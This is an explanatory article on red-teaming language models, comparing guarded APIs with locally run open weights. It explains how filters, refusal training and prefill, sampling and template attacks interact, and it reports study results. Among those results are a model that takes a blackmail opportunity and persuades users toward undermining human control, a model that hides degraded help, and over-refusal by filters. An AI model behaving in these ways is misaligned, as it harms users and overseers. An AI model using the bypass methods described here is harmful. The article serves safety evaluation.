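# Red-teaming open-weight language models locally and testing them behind a guarded API

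## What is being tested in each case

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what harmful behaviour a real attacker could get from it. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the tester usually writes requests for dangerous or criminal help, often in disguise, and examines the responses. How much the tester learns depends on how the developer has released the model. Some companies let the public reach a model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the company's computers and receive answers. Others publish the model itself as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. The same harmful request passes through different systems in the two cases, so the two tests measure different things.

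### Weights, tokens and refusals

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training that set the weights. Pre-training runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. Post-training is smaller and more selective, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers to turn a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

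Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and the public can use it only through interfaces the developer controls. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code.

The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything written so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software around the network then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If x is the request, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, and θ stands for the weights, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

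P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The developer rewards refusals, or supplies examples of them, until the model is likely to begin its response to such a request with the opening words of a refusal. This does not normally erase what the model learned in pre-training, and because it only changes the probability of a refusal, a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks.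 The testers ran those tasks again, and a few repeats got past the refusals.

### One request, two routes

The public rarely uses a bare model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. It notes that such a system may also filter harmful inputs or outputs. A guarded API is a programming interface to this kind of system, in which the provider adds filters, monitoring and account rules around the model.

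Suppose someone wants help breaking into a company's network and sends the request to a guarded API. They need an account, which the provider may tie to a verified identity, and the provider limits how many requests the account can make. An input filter, often a smaller model that only classifies text, checks the request first and may block it before it reaches the main model. Otherwise the provider's software adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt), sets how much randomness to allow, and passes everything to the model, which may refuse because of its training. If the model complies, an output filter can still block the answer. The provider logs the exchange, and its staff can later link it to others from the same account, ban the user, and change the filters or the model so that the same approach stops working. Providers differ in how many of these measures they use, but the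 provider makes all of these choices, and the user controls only the wording of the request and at most a few settings.

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, there is no account, and no filter unless the user installs one. The user can write the system prompt or omit it, set how random the output is, and even type the first words of the model's answer. The developer's only remaining safeguard is refusal training, which is stored in the weights, and the user can weaken it by training the model further or editing its internals. Nobody inspects the answers or keeps a log, and if the model refuses, the user can try again, which takes some computing time.

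*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor usage, limit request rates, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these for a downloaded copy. The table lists the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Behind a guarded API | Does it survive download? | Can the person running the copy remove it? |
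|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Provider screens each request | No, unless the developer publishes a filter and the user installs it | Yes, by not running it |
| Refusal training | Model declines; only the provider can alter the weights | Yes, inside the weights | Often, by further training or by editing the internals |
| Output filter | Provider screens each answer | No, unless the developer publishes a filter and the user installs it | Yes, by not running it |
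| Account monitoring | Provider logs and reviews use | No | Nothing to remove |
| Rate limit | Provider caps the number of requests | No; the user's hardware is the only cap | Nothing to remove |
| Ban | Provider closes the account | No | Nothing to remove |
| Patch | Provider updates the model or filters for all users at once | Only if the user installs the new version | Yes, by keeping the old version |
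| Withdrawal | Provider switches the model off | No; the developer can stop new downloads, but existing copies stay | Nothing to remove |

Some developers publish filters alongside their weights, so the filter rows need a qualification. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) classes such filters as external safeguards that users can trivially disable. UK AISI still sees value in them against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for firms that build products on the model.

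The last two rows matter most when something goes wrong after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Removing the file from the main sites would still hinder casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

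Models behind a guarded API can still be jailbroken. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any topic) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. xAI and Google can patch these models, so a successful attack on a closed system may soon stop working, whereas one on a downloaded model works for as long as anyone keeps the file.

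### Open weights behind someone's API

Some open-weight models are too big to run on the user's own machine. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, says that an individual with hardware at home cannot run a model of 2.8 trillion weights. People without a suitable cluster of chips can use such a model through a host, which may be the developer or an independent company that has downloaded the weights and sells access. A host can put filters, logs, limits and bans around an open-weight model just as the provider of a closed model does. Its customers are then in the same position as any API user, except that they can switch to another host, which may run the same weights with fewer checks and is not bound by the first host's bans.

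A red-team result from a hosted open-weight model applies to that host's service. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using an API from Z.ai or another host. It warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially for safeguards. Testers who run the weights themselves still have choices to make, such as which version of the model to use. CAISI chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

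Sometimes testers can only reach a model through its host's API. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, began serving its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and said it would release the weights on July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, so the two institutes had to test the model through an API that anyone with the weights would not need. Because of the hosting setup, they could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

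Developers can also use the hosted stage as a trial period before releasing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the developer's own account, but the order makes sense because every step before publication is reversible.

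### What an attack success rate counts

Red-teamers once reported mostly what they had found, in words. More and more they report a number, the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful, useful answer under a given attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break the number into parts, and with slightly simplified notation it looks like this:

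attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ); φ), Pᵢ )

The tester starts with n harmful requests, P₁ to Pₙ. The attack τ rewrites each one, for instance by adding a phrase that pushes the model to agree. L is the target, and φ stands for its settings, such as the system prompt and the randomness. J is a judge, human or automatic, that marks each response 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Every part of the test setup can affect the result. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When the stated purpose of a request changed from open harm to research, with the same technical content, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. In 15 percent of the responses, the model began by refusing or warning and then supplied the content anyway. A judge that checked only for words of refusal would wrongly count those responses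 as safe.

L differs between an API and a local copy. Behind a guarded API, L is the model plus every filter that may block the request or the answer. On a private machine, L is the model alone, and the tester fully controls φ. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. As an example of an invalid comparison, they cite comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. Success rates of 5 percent through an API and 40 percent on a downloaded model may not be comparable for the same reason. The gap may come from better refusal training in the first model, a good input filter in front of it, or both, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which. Their analysis covers only prompting attacks and excludes attacks that use access to the weights, which they say need a different setup.

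### Willingness and ability

These technical choices depend on which of two questions is being tested: whether the system as it stands will help an attacker, or what the model could do if nothing stopped it. Hadley distinguishes a model's disposition from its capability. A model may know how to do harm but refuse, or it may agree readily and give useless advice. Testers should leave every safeguard on for the first question, but they want them off for the second, because a refusal on a capability test looks like a lack of skill.

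In its work on GLM-5.2, CAISI used different setups to measure capability and safeguards. It distinguishes system-level safeguards, which are outside the weights, from model-level ones such as refusal training. It disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models when measuring capability. To measure safeguards, it ran American models in their public form, including filters, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, because that is how the model would run on a user's own server.

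GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten longer tasks in which it worked step by step as an agent to build a working exploit, with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers used only prompts, while anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals.

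CAISI left refusal training in place for all its tests, including the capability tests, so its capability scores do not fully answer the second question. This probably had little effect on the exploit-building results, because GLM-5.2 was not refusing that work. In biology, where the model did refuse some sensitive requests, testing with refusals in place could miss more of what the model can do.

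Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators can judge a closed model as its provider deploys it, with its system prompt, refusal training and monitoring in place, but should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. This is a sound default, though each test has some relevance to the other type of release. Someone who stole closed weights would have the same freedom as any owner of an open model, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known confirmed public case as of December 2025. Many people who download an open model will never modify it, so the original model's refusals govern what they get. That protection is limited because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can remove the refusals and upload the result for unskilled users.

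## How results change when the provider's filters are gone

The success rate that a tester measures through a guarded API is a product of several rates, one for each layer of safeguards. Take 1,000 harmful requests. An input filter stops 95 percent of them, which leaves 50 for the model. The model refuses 80 percent of the 50 and answers 10. An output filter blocks 90 percent of the answers, and 1 reaches the user:

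0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001

Someone who downloads the model faces only the model's own refusals, not the provider's filters. All 1,000 requests reach the model, and if it refuses 80 percent of them, it answers the other 200. The attack success rate rises from 0.1 percent behind the API to 20 percent, with no change to the weights.

A model that never refuses can also produce a result of 1 in 1,000. Behind the same input filter, it would answer all 50 requests that arrive. If its output filter stops 98 percent of those answers, 1 gets through, as before. A model with no filters would produce the same result by refusing 999 requests.

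| System | Requests that reach the model | Requests the model answers | Answers that reach the user | Answers if the filters are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses 80%, two filters | 50 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| Model never refuses, stronger output filter | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Model refuses 99.9%, no filters | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counts from each stage would narrow this down but not settle it. In the first system, only 50 requests reached the model, and the figure of 200 is right only if the model would answer the 950 blocked requests at the same rate. The total could be anywhere from 10, if it refused all 950, to 960, if it answered them all. If the filter mostly blocks blatant requests that the model would refuse anyway, the true number is below 200. It could also be higher, because the filter may easily catch disguised requests that the model would answer.

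### When layers fail together

Multiplying miss rates is always correct if each rate comes from the requests that got past the previous layer. Often, developers instead have a miss rate for each layer measured on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for these rates, which is to multiply them provided the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next any more or less likely.

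Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same request. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer lets through, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 1 percent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 5.5 percent. With a correlation of 1, they would miss 10 percent, and the second filter would add nothing.

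Correlations of about that size do occur. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that approve or block the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that a gate should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. When one of the judges was paired with a list of fixed text-matching rules, both missed 1.3 percent of the actions, much closer to the 1.4 percent expected under independence. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap arose because some actions were hard to recognise. The study also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

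Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks that adapt. They put seven safeguards around two small, older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Wherever the data were precise enough for a comparison, multiplying separately measured rates underestimated the share of attacks that got through the combined safeguards. A safeguard's strength also depended on the attack. One filter, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, cut the success rate of one attack from 74 percent to 3 percent, but let through 19 percent of attacks written by a different method with a thirtieth of the search budget. A claim that a filter stops 95 percent of requests therefore applies only to the set of attacks used to test it.

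### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks four closed-weight models by how well the whole system resists jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. They combined these into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They applied the attacks to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

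Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests with the same 50 percent cutoff, then ran those that passed on all 72. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one domain, so the term is narrower here than it might seem.

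Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for the other two models, so the team calculated a statistical lower bound. They are 95 percent confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. These figures compare averages with a lower bound, but the gap remains when Timm and colleagues model a single attacker who stops at the first success. In that model, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where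 it failed, and jailbreaking the strongest models still costs more than $14,000.

The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the tests exclude attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which can work better against strong defences. The automatic graders missed 24 percent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers confirmed, so the counts are probably too low. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Developers have released newer models since July, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has November results for some of them, including a 1.4 percent chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons breaks GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt. The tracker uses a different measure, so the two sets of results don't form one series.

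As a baseline, the team sent the same requests ten times each with no jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected them before the model wrote anything. This gives some idea of whether the provider's filter or the model itself was blocking requests. Claude Fable 5's API rejected every request in every domain before it reached the model, so the baseline gives no evidence of how the model would have responded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's API rejected nearly all the biology requests, and Grok 4.5's rejected more than 80 percent of them. Neither API rejected any requests about explosives or hacking.

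Biology is also the one domain where the team found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. (FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, which conflicts with the report.) For Gemini and Grok, a biology filter is likely much of the reason. If so, their weights might be no more robust in biology than in other domains once the filter is gone. The evidence is circumstantial, because these rejection rates are for undisguised requests. In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected under 3 percent of requests up front, yet no universal jailbreak worked. Either refusal training or a later check on the model's reasoning or output stopped those attacks.

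### One model with and without its filter

Running the same model with and without a filter directly shows what the filter contributes. DeepSeek did this for its open-weight model R1, and the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the results. The filter on DeepSeek's own service is what the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the whole exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks it against eleven safety standards. The service may then retract the answer.

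The testers wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on crime, discrimination, harm and ethics. They asked the questions directly, then again with jailbreak text from a collection of 2,232 templates. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the table shows the share it marked unsafe.

| System | Direct questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
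| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as served | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1, as served | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Under jailbreaks, R1 has the highest unsafe rate in the table when it runs alone and one of the lowest with risk control. As in the worked example, testing only through DeepSeek's service would make R1 and V3 look almost equally robust. Their unsafe rates are 2 points apart with risk control but nearly 50 points apart without it.

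The filter also removed a larger share of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks (95 percent) than to direct questions (about 66 percent). Applying the 66 percent figure to R1's unfiltered jailbreak results would therefore have overestimated how many unsafe answers got through. DeepSeek doesn't explain the difference, but jailbreak text may contain more of the listed keywords, and the reviewing model has instructions to watch for manipulation. The jailbreaks were ready-made templates attached at random, so an attacker who tuned prompts against the filter would probably do better.

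The filter's apparent effect also depends on the questions. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score falls from 89.3 to 35.0 without the filter. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's weakness there to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Averaged over six public benchmarks, the score falls only from 95.0 to 85.9. A drawback of the filter is that R1's service declined 27.3 percent of direct questions with it, compared with 5.6 percent without it. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, on a model from early 2025, but only the filter changed between the paired runs, so the comparison isolates its effect unusually well.

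An August 2026 audit of Kimi K3 by the firm Anzen Research is harder to interpret because the two services it compared differed in both filtering and reasoning. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with the filter active and the model reasoning at length before it answered, and on Together, an independent host that ran the published weights with no filter and with reasoning switched off. In a fictional scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it took it in 4 percent of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22 to 26 percent on Together's, depending on the grader. Its honesty score was 0.94 on Moonshot's service and 0.51 on Together's. In a test of harmful persuasion, it tried to persuade users in 7 percent of cases that involved undermining human control on Moonshot's service and in 95 percent on Together's.

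The filter, reasoning and host all changed at once, so none of these gaps measures the effect of the filter alone. Agarwal attributes the gap in honesty to reasoning, which is plausible, but the filter could also contribute because a blocked answer contains no lie. Running the model on Together with reasoning switched on would have isolated the effect of reasoning. Agarwal treats the Moonshot results as a lower bound on misbehaviour and warns against quoting results from any single configuration.

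The filter's effect is clearest on harmless questions. XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, includes safe questions that sound dangerous. According to the audit's main text, the model hosted on Together refused 4 percent of them, while 70 percent failed on Moonshot's service, mostly because the filter returned an empty reply. The audit's appendix lists different XSTest figures, so the exact rates are uncertain.

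A filter can also make a model look less capable. Agarwal gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 1,273-question multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, and the provider's filter blocked 757 of the questions. The model scored 65.1 percent on the questions that got through, but only 26.4 percent if the blocked questions are counted as wrong. Its score on the full test without the filter might also differ from 65.1 percent, because the blocked questions could be easier or harder than the rest.

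### Differences between hosts

Li, He and colleagues found 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in a late-2025 sample of the market (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). They list numerical precision and safety filters among the things that vary between hosts, but they measured price, speed and compatibility, not safety.

Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Hosts often round 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and slightly changes the probability of every token. This usually makes little difference, but if a refusal and a helpful answer are almost equally likely, a small change in the probabilities of the first few tokens can decide which one the user gets.

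*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested two small open models on an ordinary task, sorting technical support requests. It ran them first through a host that documented 8-bit and 4-bit versions, then through one that documented 16-bit. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.255 to 0.409 on the second host, partly because more of its answers were in a readable format. Without examples, it fell from 0.378 to 0.319. Qwen 2.5 7B's score hardly changed with or without examples. Host and precision changed together, so either could be the cause. Either way, a red-teamer who compares two models on different hosts could mistake a difference of this kind for a difference in safety training.

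The system prompt matters for similar reasons. The French government runs a public site where people compare different models' answers. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the project, reports that the site at first ran open models with no system prompt, while closed ones usually came with default instructions. One open model needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. A safety test can have the same flaw if one model gets instructions to be careful and the other gets none.

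Models also need a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin. Refusal training uses text in this format, so a model may refuse less reliably if a host or a local tester applies the wrong template. The template can also control reasoning. The tests in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) used it to switch reasoning off in Qwen and Mistral models. The study counts each combination of model version, precision and generation settings as a separate system, which is a sensible rule for red-teamers too.

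Closed models have a similar problem, because even a careful API test may not reflect what most of the public uses. Providers generally don't reveal which exact version answers in the chat product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the nearest matching APIs from the same companies.

### Working out which layer blocked a request

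When a test produces no harmful answer, the tester needs to know whether the model or a filter stopped it. Moonshot's filter returned empty replies, which a grader could count as refusals on a safety test and as mistakes on a knowledge test. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says that when one of its filters blocks an answer, the API returns a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. According to a separate Anthropic guide, the model's own refusals carry the same label, and only a further field shows which filter stepped in. A script that counts only the label will therefore mix the model's refusals with filter blocks, which would disappear if someone had the weights.

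The answer may come from a different model. Developers can set Anthropic's API to pass requests that Claude Fable 5's filters block to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8 percent of its tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, and evaluators had to choose whether to score Fable 5 alone or the service as customers get it. Models can also be substituted without the developer asking. Yang requested one version of a Claude model and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered.

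Testers can't log some interventions because the provider doesn't disclose them. The programmer Simon Willison recounts on his blog that Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company said it would make these interventions visible. While they were hidden, a tester could easily have mistaken the weaker answers for the model's real ability.

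A usable log records the host, the model version that answered, the precision, the system prompt, the template and the generation settings, including whether reasoning was on. For each request, it includes the raw response and the stated reason for stopping. It keeps separate counts of blocks before generation, refusals by the model, blocks after generation and answers from a substitute model. DeepSeek's tests put the model's refusals and the system's blocks in one category, so readers can estimate how much the filter added only from the paired runs.

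Switching off one safeguard layer at a time is more reliable than any log. Anyone with the weights can do this on their own machine, but with a closed model, only the provider or a tester with the kind of access CAISI had can do it.

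## What control over text generation gives a local tester

A local user can weaken the effect of refusal training without changing the model's weights, because they also control the software that turns its probabilities into text.

### What the user can set

The simplest control is the system prompt. Meta's Llama 2, for example, came with an official system prompt that stressed safety, and anyone running the model can delete or replace it. A local tester also controls the chat template. A provider's software normally puts the customer's message into the template, and the model then writes its turn. On a private machine, the tester can put text anywhere in the template, including after the marker that opens the model's turn.

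Sampling settings govern how the software picks each token. The best known is temperature, T. The network gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens with a word of refusal 99 percent of the time and an agreeable word 1 percent. At T = 2 the odds of refusal fall from 99 to 1 to the square root of 99, about 10 to 1, so the agreeable word comes up about 9 percent of the time. Many APIs also let customers adjust the temperature, but within limits the provider chooses.

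Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate steps, enclosed in markers, before the final answer. A hosted service can hide this text from its customers. Someone running the model locally can read all of it, cut it short, skip it or write part of it.

The user can also write the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no record of who wrote them, so it continues from the user's words just as it would from its own.

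### Why the first words matter so much

If the user fixes the first k tokens of the answer, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model's first free choice is the token after them:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ; θ)

The probabilities of the first k tokens no longer matter. Suppose refusal training has cut the chance of a compliant opening to 1 in 1,000, but the model still gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time after such an opening. An ordinary request then succeeds with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, compared with 0.9 when the opening is already in place.

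Refusal training tends to change a model's behaviour mostly over the first few tokens of an answer, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, each model opened about 96 percent of its responses with one or two stock refusal phrases.

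They then took the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no refusal training, and prefilled their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety benefit by training a model only to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

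To check whether training had actually taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to the chat and base models and compared their predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. At position k it is:

Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log[ P_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

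The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so late in a harmful answer the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model never trained to refuse.

The likely cause is the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. When developers train with rewards, they score answers the model itself produces, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, they have almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

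Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests and 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. They then prefilled the responses of the original and fine-tuned models with the first tokens of harmful answers. The table shows how often each model went on to produce harmful content.

| Tokens prefilled | Original model | Retrained model |
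|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The retraining also helped against an attack that only varies the sampling settings, cutting its success rate from 54.9 to 11.3 percent. This fits the shallow account, since an unlucky first token matters less if the model can still refuse later. General helpfulness fell slightly. Because the retraining examples contained the same kind of opening as the test, the table provides little evidence of how the model would handle other kinds.

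Later work has extended refusals deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. The resulting models also resisted prefilling better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open the model's turn and inserted them partway through an answer. The model's internal activations at those markers separated harmful text from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer as the answer went on. So a model's activations can strongly indicate harm deep into an answer while the model keeps writing it. A defence could use this signal, but if it depends on inserting the markers, anyone running the weights can leave them out.

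### Fifty open-weight models

Most early studies of prefilling covered a few models and a few kinds of opening. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 strategies on 50 models from six developers. Each strategy is a type of opening, such as a plain statement of agreement or an imitation of a system message. The team prepared five versions of each strategy for every request, using a publicly available model with its refusals already removed to write most of them.

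The main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success only if both automatic graders judged it substantially helpful. For comparison, the team sent each request 115 times with no prefill, to match the 23 × 5 attempts with one. Any difference between the two conditions therefore comes from the prefills, not from extra tries.

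With the single best strategy, success rates on the large recent models ranged from 74 percent for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 to over 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and two others. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When success with any of the 23 strategies counted, nearly every model came close to 100 percent, and Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 75 percent.

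The effect of prefilling varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests without any prefill, which left little room for prefilling to raise the rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one of the two models that refused most reliably without prefilling, but it still failed on more than nine requests in ten once the team used the right prefill. Larger models in the same family were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

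Success depended heavily on the type of opening. On six recent models, a generic expression of agreement succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. One that named the requested topic reached 47.1 percent, and the best strategy, which imitated system messages, reached 73.7 percent. A better-chosen start still works on recent models, but they no longer fit the simplest form of the shallow account well, which suggests that any agreeable start should be enough.

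Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with versions of three models that others had edited to remove refusals. The edited versions gave harmful help on 78 to 98 percent of requests, roughly what prefilling achieved with all strategies available. A judging model preferred the prefilled answers for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but for both Qwen3-Next models it usually preferred the edited versions' answers because they were clearer and more complete. Prefilling doesn't change the weights, so testers also need to try it on safeguards designed to survive weight tampering.

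These success rates come mostly from general questions that needed little reasoning, so they could be different for harder technical tasks. No specialist checked whether the answers were correct.

### Openings for models that reason first

A tester can prefill a reasoning model's output at the start of its reasoning or at the start of its final answer. In their main test, Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is right for a private machine, where the user can read everything. On a service that hid the reasoning, the customer would see only the refusal.

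gpt-oss-120b was much harder to move in this way. Prefills in its reasoning worked on only 25 percent of requests, even with every strategy available. This model usually starts by assessing whether the request is allowed. A generic opening comes before that assessment but doesn't replace it, so the model can still conclude that it should refuse.

The team got around this by giving the model an empty reasoning stage and prefilling the final answer, which succeeded on at least 99 percent of requests. But when the model skipped its reasoning, its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from the normal 96.2 percent by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every strategy. A tester who used this method to measure dangerous capability could seriously underestimate what the model can do on tasks that need reasoning.

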